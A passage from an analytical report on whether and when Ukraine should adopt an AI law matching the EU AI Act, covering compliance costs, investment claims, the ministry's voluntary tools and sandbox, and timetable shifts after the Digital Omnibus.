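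A matching law could be a step towards such an agreement. Ukraine's 2014 Association Agreement with the EU provides for mutual acceptance of conformity assessments for certain industrial goods, once Ukraine has fully aligned its legislation, institutions and standards in the sector. The two sides would have to negotiate a similar arrangement for AI separately. In the meantime, Ukraine could accept EU certificates on its own, which would save the X-ray company from paying for two assessments.

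### How many companies this affects

Ukraine had more than 240 AI companies with over 6,100 specialists in January 2026, and its AI market was worth nearly $420 million in 2025. These figures come from European Pravda's summary of a column by Stanislav Yukhymenko of the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting, a Ukrainian think tank. Counts vary with the definition, and the Polish association put the number of companies developing AI software at over 2,000. Yukhymenko wrote that a significant share of the sector already exports or plans to, but the summary gives no figure for sales to the EU, the figure most relevant to the market access argument.

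The ministry's White Paper cites a survey in which 125 of 219 AI companies (57%) had their headquarters abroad, and takes this as a sign that Ukrainian business focuses mainly on international markets. That may be true, but the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of whether it has customers in the EU. The same survey found that 34 companies (about 15%) make AI components or joint products for others. This figure is more useful because an EU firm will hesitate to build such a component into its own product if the supplier can't show that it complies with the Act.

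Yukhymenko estimated that if 10–15% of Ukrainian AI companies (roughly 24 to 36) develop high-risk systems, complying with the Act could cost the sector tens of millions of euros over three to five years. If those companies bore most of the cost, and it came to only €20 million, each would pay between about €550,000 and €830,000. That would be a heavy burden in a sector where the market is worth under $2 million a year per company. However, the estimate is rough and based on an assumed share, and exporters would have to pay much of the cost whether or not Ukraine passed a law. The extra cost of a matching Ukrainian law would fall on companies that sell high-risk systems only in Ukraine, and nobody seems to have counted those.

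The ministry also relies on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of international companies to follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than meeting the stricter standard. If the effect is strong, many Ukrainian exporters will comply at home anyway. This makes a matching law cheaper for them but less necessary for entering the EU market.

### Whether identical rules attract investment

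Fedorov wrote in his foreword to the White Paper that harmonisation would bring more investment into Ukraine, in particular through identical legal regimes. A German fund that already knows the AI Act, for example, would not have to pay lawyers to study a different Ukrainian law, and could judge more easily whether a start-up was ready to sell in Germany. The ministry did not estimate how much investment this might bring, or give an example of a country where it had happened. SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* repeated the claim in June 2026, again as an expectation.

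Critics expect the opposite. A July 2026 blog post, Коментарі Україна's *Пастка на €35 млн* ("The €35 million trap"), takes its title from the Act's maximum fixed fine. It argues that the United States and China are investing hundreds of billions in frontier models, the most capable AI systems, while Europe has chosen what it calls hyper-regulation, and that capital is fleeing overseas as a result. It urges Ukraine to learn from this before parliament votes on a Ukrainian AI Act.

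The contrast in spending is real, but it doesn't prove that the Act is the cause, because American companies had far more capital and computing power than European ones well before the Act came into force. Frontier models are also a poor guide to Ukraine's prospects. Fedorov himself said in 2025 that Ukraine had no large-scale models of its own and no cloud infrastructure comparable to Amazon's or Microsoft's. An investor in a 20-person Kyiv start-up is more likely to ask about the war, the founders and the customers than about the rules for systemic-risk models, though the cost of complying with the high-risk rules could put some investors off.

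How much a matching law matters to investors also depends on where the start-up sells. If its customers are in the EU, it has to comply with the AI Act anyway, so a Ukrainian analogue changes little for its investors. If it sells only to American companies, a faithful analogue would mostly not apply to its product, because the Act regulates what providers put on the local market, not what they export. The law would matter most to investors in companies that sell high-risk systems to Ukrainian banks, hospitals and employers. For them, it would bring new costs immediately, but benefits only if the company later expanded into the EU or Ukraine joined it.

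## When to legislate and the argument against premature rules

The ministry had good reason to hold off on legislating in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. That reason mostly disappeared when the Act came into force in August 2024. The remaining reasons are better arguments for phasing in a law than for delaying its passage.

A Ukrainian AI law could be premature because the EU text is not settled, because companies can't yet comply, or because no regulator exists to enforce it. The ministry has used all three arguments, usually together, but each would justify a different delay.

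### Three ways to legislate too early

If Ukraine copies an unsettled text, it may have to rewrite its law when the text changes. This was a serious risk in the autumn of 2023, because EU negotiators did not agree on the rules for general-purpose models until that December. In its White Paper, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation argued more broadly that laws on online trade could draw on long experience of ordinary trade, and data protection law on experience with paper files, but AI in its present form had never existed offline. "We are starting almost from scratch," the ministry wrote. It thought Ukraine should let other countries legislate first and learn from their mistakes.

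The broader version would justify a much longer wait, because a country's mistakes only become visible once it enforces its rules. The EU's main high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. A Ukrainian bill written in 2026 can draw on the EU's text and arguments, but not on experience of enforcing those duties.

The argument about companies is that they need time to learn what the law will require. The maker of the CV-screening tool would have to test for bias, write documentation and build in logs, and a small company may never have done any of this. But parliament can also give companies time by passing a law early and setting a later date for it to apply, as the EU did. Companies then know their duties and deadline, whereas during a voluntary phase they know only that a law will come at some point. A company short of money in wartime will probably put off work that has no due date.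 The ministry partly accepted this when it proposed to delay some of the future law's provisions.

The ministry argued that penalties would achieve little if the state could not find the offenders. The state "would simply not be physically able to fine or ban all products" that broke a premature law, so careful companies would pay to comply while others ignored the rules. This is a strong argument against bringing duties into force before there are inspectors, but it doesn't justify waiting for a regulator before passing any law, because a regulator gets its powers and budget from a law. Parliament could create the regulator first and have the duties start once it has staff.

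### The 2023 roadmap

The ministry's roadmap of October 2023 had two stages. The first, the two to three years of voluntary tools, was also meant to let officials study the market and build the capacity to regulate it. The White Paper later explained the main tools:

- **Risk assessment:** a questionnaire that rates a product's effect on human rights as low, medium or high. Ukraine would adapt HUDERIA, a method developed at the Council of Europe.
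- **Regulatory sandbox:** state experts check a product against the whole of the future law. Places would go mainly to products with a medium or high impact, with some preference for small firms.
- **Labelling:** a developer fills in a web form about its training data, algorithms and the decisions its system makes, and gets a label for its website, rather like a food label. The developer chooses how much to disclose, and the label certifies nothing.
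- **Guidance:** general recommendations, and others for particular fields such as the media.
- **Codes of conduct:** companies make voluntary promises. The ministry considered asking signatories for periodic reports or holding quarterly meetings with them.

There would also be a platform for legal advice, with some law firms working for free.

The second stage was legislation, which the ministry would start drafting in 2024, once the EU had adopted its Act. It sketched drafts for 2024, 2026 and 2027, apparently covering 20%, 50% and then all of the EU text, so the drafting would overlap with the voluntary stage. The White Paper was more definite and proposed starting "immediately after the final adoption" of the Act.

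The ministry planned to introduce the law once companies had received the tools and existing protections for citizens were no longer enough, but it gave no test for the second condition. It also expected the second stage to begin at about the time the EU sent Ukraine its formal requirements, which was a good forecast. The accession conditions for digital policy arrived in March 2026, and the working group on the bill first met that June, two years and eight months after the roadmap.

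### What the voluntary tools achieved

The sandbox has the clearest results. According to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* (2026), it attracted 90 applications in a year, and 15 products passed an audit by a pool of 23 experts. The sandbox helps the companies involved and gives officials practice in judging real products. But Ukraine has more than 240 AI companies, so the 15 products came from at most about 6% of them.

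The government wants the sandbox to grow quickly. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's draft *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028 of the Strategy* sets a target of 200 tested projects by June 2028. From 15 in June 2026, reaching that target would require testing more than 90 a year, about six times the sandbox's first-year rate. A later version, Мінцифри's *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), keeps the target. The ministry planned the sandbox as preparation for regulation, but under this version it will become permanent only after parliament or the government has given it a legal basis.

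Risk assessment is further behind. The ministry called it a key tool because the sandbox and the advice platform both need a way to rate products. Ukraine has held HUDERIA workshops, but both versions of the plan schedule the online self-assessment for December 2027. The draft plan schedules the AI bill to go to the cabinet a year earlier. Companies could still use the tool before the law took effect, but for much less time than the roadmap implied.

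Fourteen technology companies have founded what the ministry calls Ukraine's first organisation for the ethical use of AI. They include the writing assistant company Grammarly, the software companies MacPaw and SoftServe, and the ride-hailing service Uklon. The ministry has also published a glossary and 11 recommendations on using algorithms safely. Its June 2026 account of the first stage, as dev.ua reported it, did not include labelling or the legal advice platform.

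The ministry concluded that Ukraine "is ready for clear legislative rules". That may be true of the government, which by then had spent almost three years on the subject. It's hard to tell whether companies are ready, because the ministry counted applications, audits and members. A better measure would be how many makers of high-risk systems could complete a conformity assessment today, but the ministry does not seem to have published that figure.

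### How the timetable moved

| Date | Plan for the law |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Drafting to start in 2024, with a last draft in 2027 |
| June 2025 | Fedorov: no hurry, and no date |
| October 2025 | Self-regulation by 2027, legislation by 2030 |
| April 2026 | Law passed by December 2028 |
| June 2026 | Bill written during 2026 |

These dates refer to different stages, and writing a bill, passing it and applying it can each take years. The clearest delay is in the drafting. The working group first met 22 months after the AI Act came into force in August 2024, so the lack of an EU text can't explain that gap. The current schedule in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Regulation* gives 2023–2026 as the period for developing the Ukrainian law, which includes the gap.

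Fedorov backed away from copying the EU in June 2025, citing Ukraine's undeveloped AI market. According to NV, he also said there was still time to adopt EU acts, "so we're not rushing here". Ionan, who was advising him by then, is not on record about the timing. The market argument makes sense for frontier models, which Ukraine does not build, but less so for most of the Act, which also covers imported systems. In a January 2024 survey cited in the White Paper, 29% of Ukrainians said they used AI. An unfair rejection by a foreign hiring tool harms a Ukrainian applicant just as much when the country's own AI industry is small.

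That October, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine was still aiming to legislate only by 2030, but work then sped up. The working group of parliament's digital committee has more than 100 members, including MPs, officials and Ukrainian and foreign experts, according to SUD.UA. Fedorov had left the ministry by then, but the EU's conditions probably contributed more to the change, because they turned a general promise into a requirement for closing a negotiating chapter.

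24 Канал reported that by 8 September 2026 the group had worked through two sections of the bill, which contain 15 articles, and was on a third about high-risk systems. The group planned to finish the draft within the year.

The draft's first section contains the prohibitions. 24 Канал lists six, including manipulation, emotion recognition at work and predicting crime from profiling. Its list does not include social scoring, the scraping of facial images or the two bans that the Digital Omnibus added in 2026. The article may have left some out, but if the draft itself lacks them, the group will have to add them to match the Act.

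Under the second section, a digital regulator would oversee general-purpose models, while existing authorities would supervise their own sectors, such as the National Bank for finance. The government's draft plan gives AI supervision to the planned single regulator, but schedules the bill creating that regulator for June 2027, six months after the AI bill. If parliament passed the bills in that order, it would need to delay the AI duties until the regulator was ready.

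### What the Digital Omnibus changes

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, largely because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and many member states had not set up their authorities. The EU signed it in early July 2026, less than a month before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The Omnibus postponed the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

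The EU's delay supports the ministry's caution, because even the EU, with far more money and staff, could not keep the dates it had set. If Ukraine had copied the Act and its dates in 2024, the company with the CV-screening tool might have faced high-risk duties in Kyiv 16 months before it faced them in Kraków. Parliament could have postponed the duties too, but the company might already have paid for an assessment against standards that did not exist. The EU's reasons for the delay were also close to the ministry's arguments about companies and regulators.

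However, the Omnibus kept the Act's risk categories, its original bans and most of its transparency duties. These rules were stable enough to copy in 2024. Ukraine could also have avoided the problem with the dates by setting its high-risk duties to start no earlier than the EU's. The changes are a good reason not to write fixed EU deadlines into Ukrainian law, but a much weaker reason to have no law.

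Ukrainian exporters also faced confusion, even though Ukraine had waited to legislate. In June the business newspaper Економічна правда ("Economic Truth") reported that the delay would cover systems with transparency duties as well as high-risk ones. In late July, Kaprytsia warned companies that the transparency duties would still start on 2 August. An exporter who had relied on the article would have had less than a week to prepare.

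The EU will probably change the Act again. At the June 2026 committee meeting, the MP Viktoriia Podhorna recalled that an expert involved in writing the Act had expected it to need revision every two years, and she thought even that was too slow. The Act dates from 2024 and the Omnibus from 2026, so a two-year pattern would put the next revision in 2028, the year of Ukraine's own target. If an unsettled text is a reason to wait, the same reason would apply in 2028 and 2030. Podhorna concluded instead that Ukraine should change its law in step with the EU and perhaps go further.

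Kachka doubted that the EU's deregulation would achieve much. He expected it to replace some rules with others, because existing rules are very hard to give up. If he's right, Ukraine would gain little by holding out for a lighter Act. Waiting for the Act's text to settle also has no clear end date, whereas the accession timetable provides one.

### The case against delay

The White Paper pointed out that Ukrainian data protection law already applies to AI and protects people from automated decisions with legal consequences. An applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool might be able to use that law, but may never find out that they had grounds to complain. The tool's maker has no specific duty to test it for bias before selling it, and no AI law requires the employer to put a competent person in charge of it.

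The state's guidance doesn't fill this gap. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, a law firm's guide, describes the ministry's and ombudsman's materials on human rights and personal data as non-binding. Codes of conduct have a further weakness because the companies most willing to join probably have the least to change. SoftServe has a reason to join because its foreign corporate clients ask about such commitments. A firm selling software that ranks families by their neighbours' complaints would have no reason to join, and the ministry could not require it to.

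The state's use of AI is growing much faster than the law. According to SUD.UA, more than 350,000 people have used the AI assistant on the Diia portal since the autumn of 2025. An AI agent launched in the Diia app in May 2026 had about three million users in its first month. They used it to get official extracts and pay fines, which are fairly harmless tasks. The government's draft plan has at least 20 services running through the agent by December 2027, but a public page describing the algorithms behind state services is not due until that month. A code of conduct for companies does not help a citizen who disputes a decision made by the state's system.

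A survey reported in the White Paper shows some public support for acting sooner. In it, 45% of Ukrainians thought the country needed an AI law, 14% were against one and 41% were undecided. The question did not mention costs or timing, so the result is weak evidence for any particular date, but few people seem to oppose regulation as such.

The ministry replies that the voluntary tools protect people better than an early law would, because a company that builds its product responsibly does less harm than one that pays a fine afterwards. This might be true of the 15 products in the sandbox, but it can't be true of products whose makers never applied. Ukraine could also keep the tools alongside a law that began with the prohibitions. Companies need little preparation to stop selling a social-scoring system, and a small team could handle the first cases while the full regulator was still hiring.

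Parliament may also take longer than planned. Радіо Свобода, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported that a September draft of the European Commission's annual report on Ukraine noted a slowdown in parliament's work. A one-year delay would move the AI law's passage from the December 2028 target to December 2029, perhaps only months before Ukraine joined the EU.

That would leave companies worse prepared. All the Act's high-risk duties will have started in the EU by 2030, so they would apply in Ukraine from the first day of membership unless the accession treaty gave it a transition period. Passing a Ukrainian law later would not postpone them. If the law passes in 2027 and its high-risk duties start in 2029, a company that sells only in Ukraine has two years to prepare for known duties. It then has about a year under a Ukrainian regulator before EU law takes over.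 If the law passes in December 2029, the company will have had six years of voluntary tools but only a few months' notice of its actual obligations.
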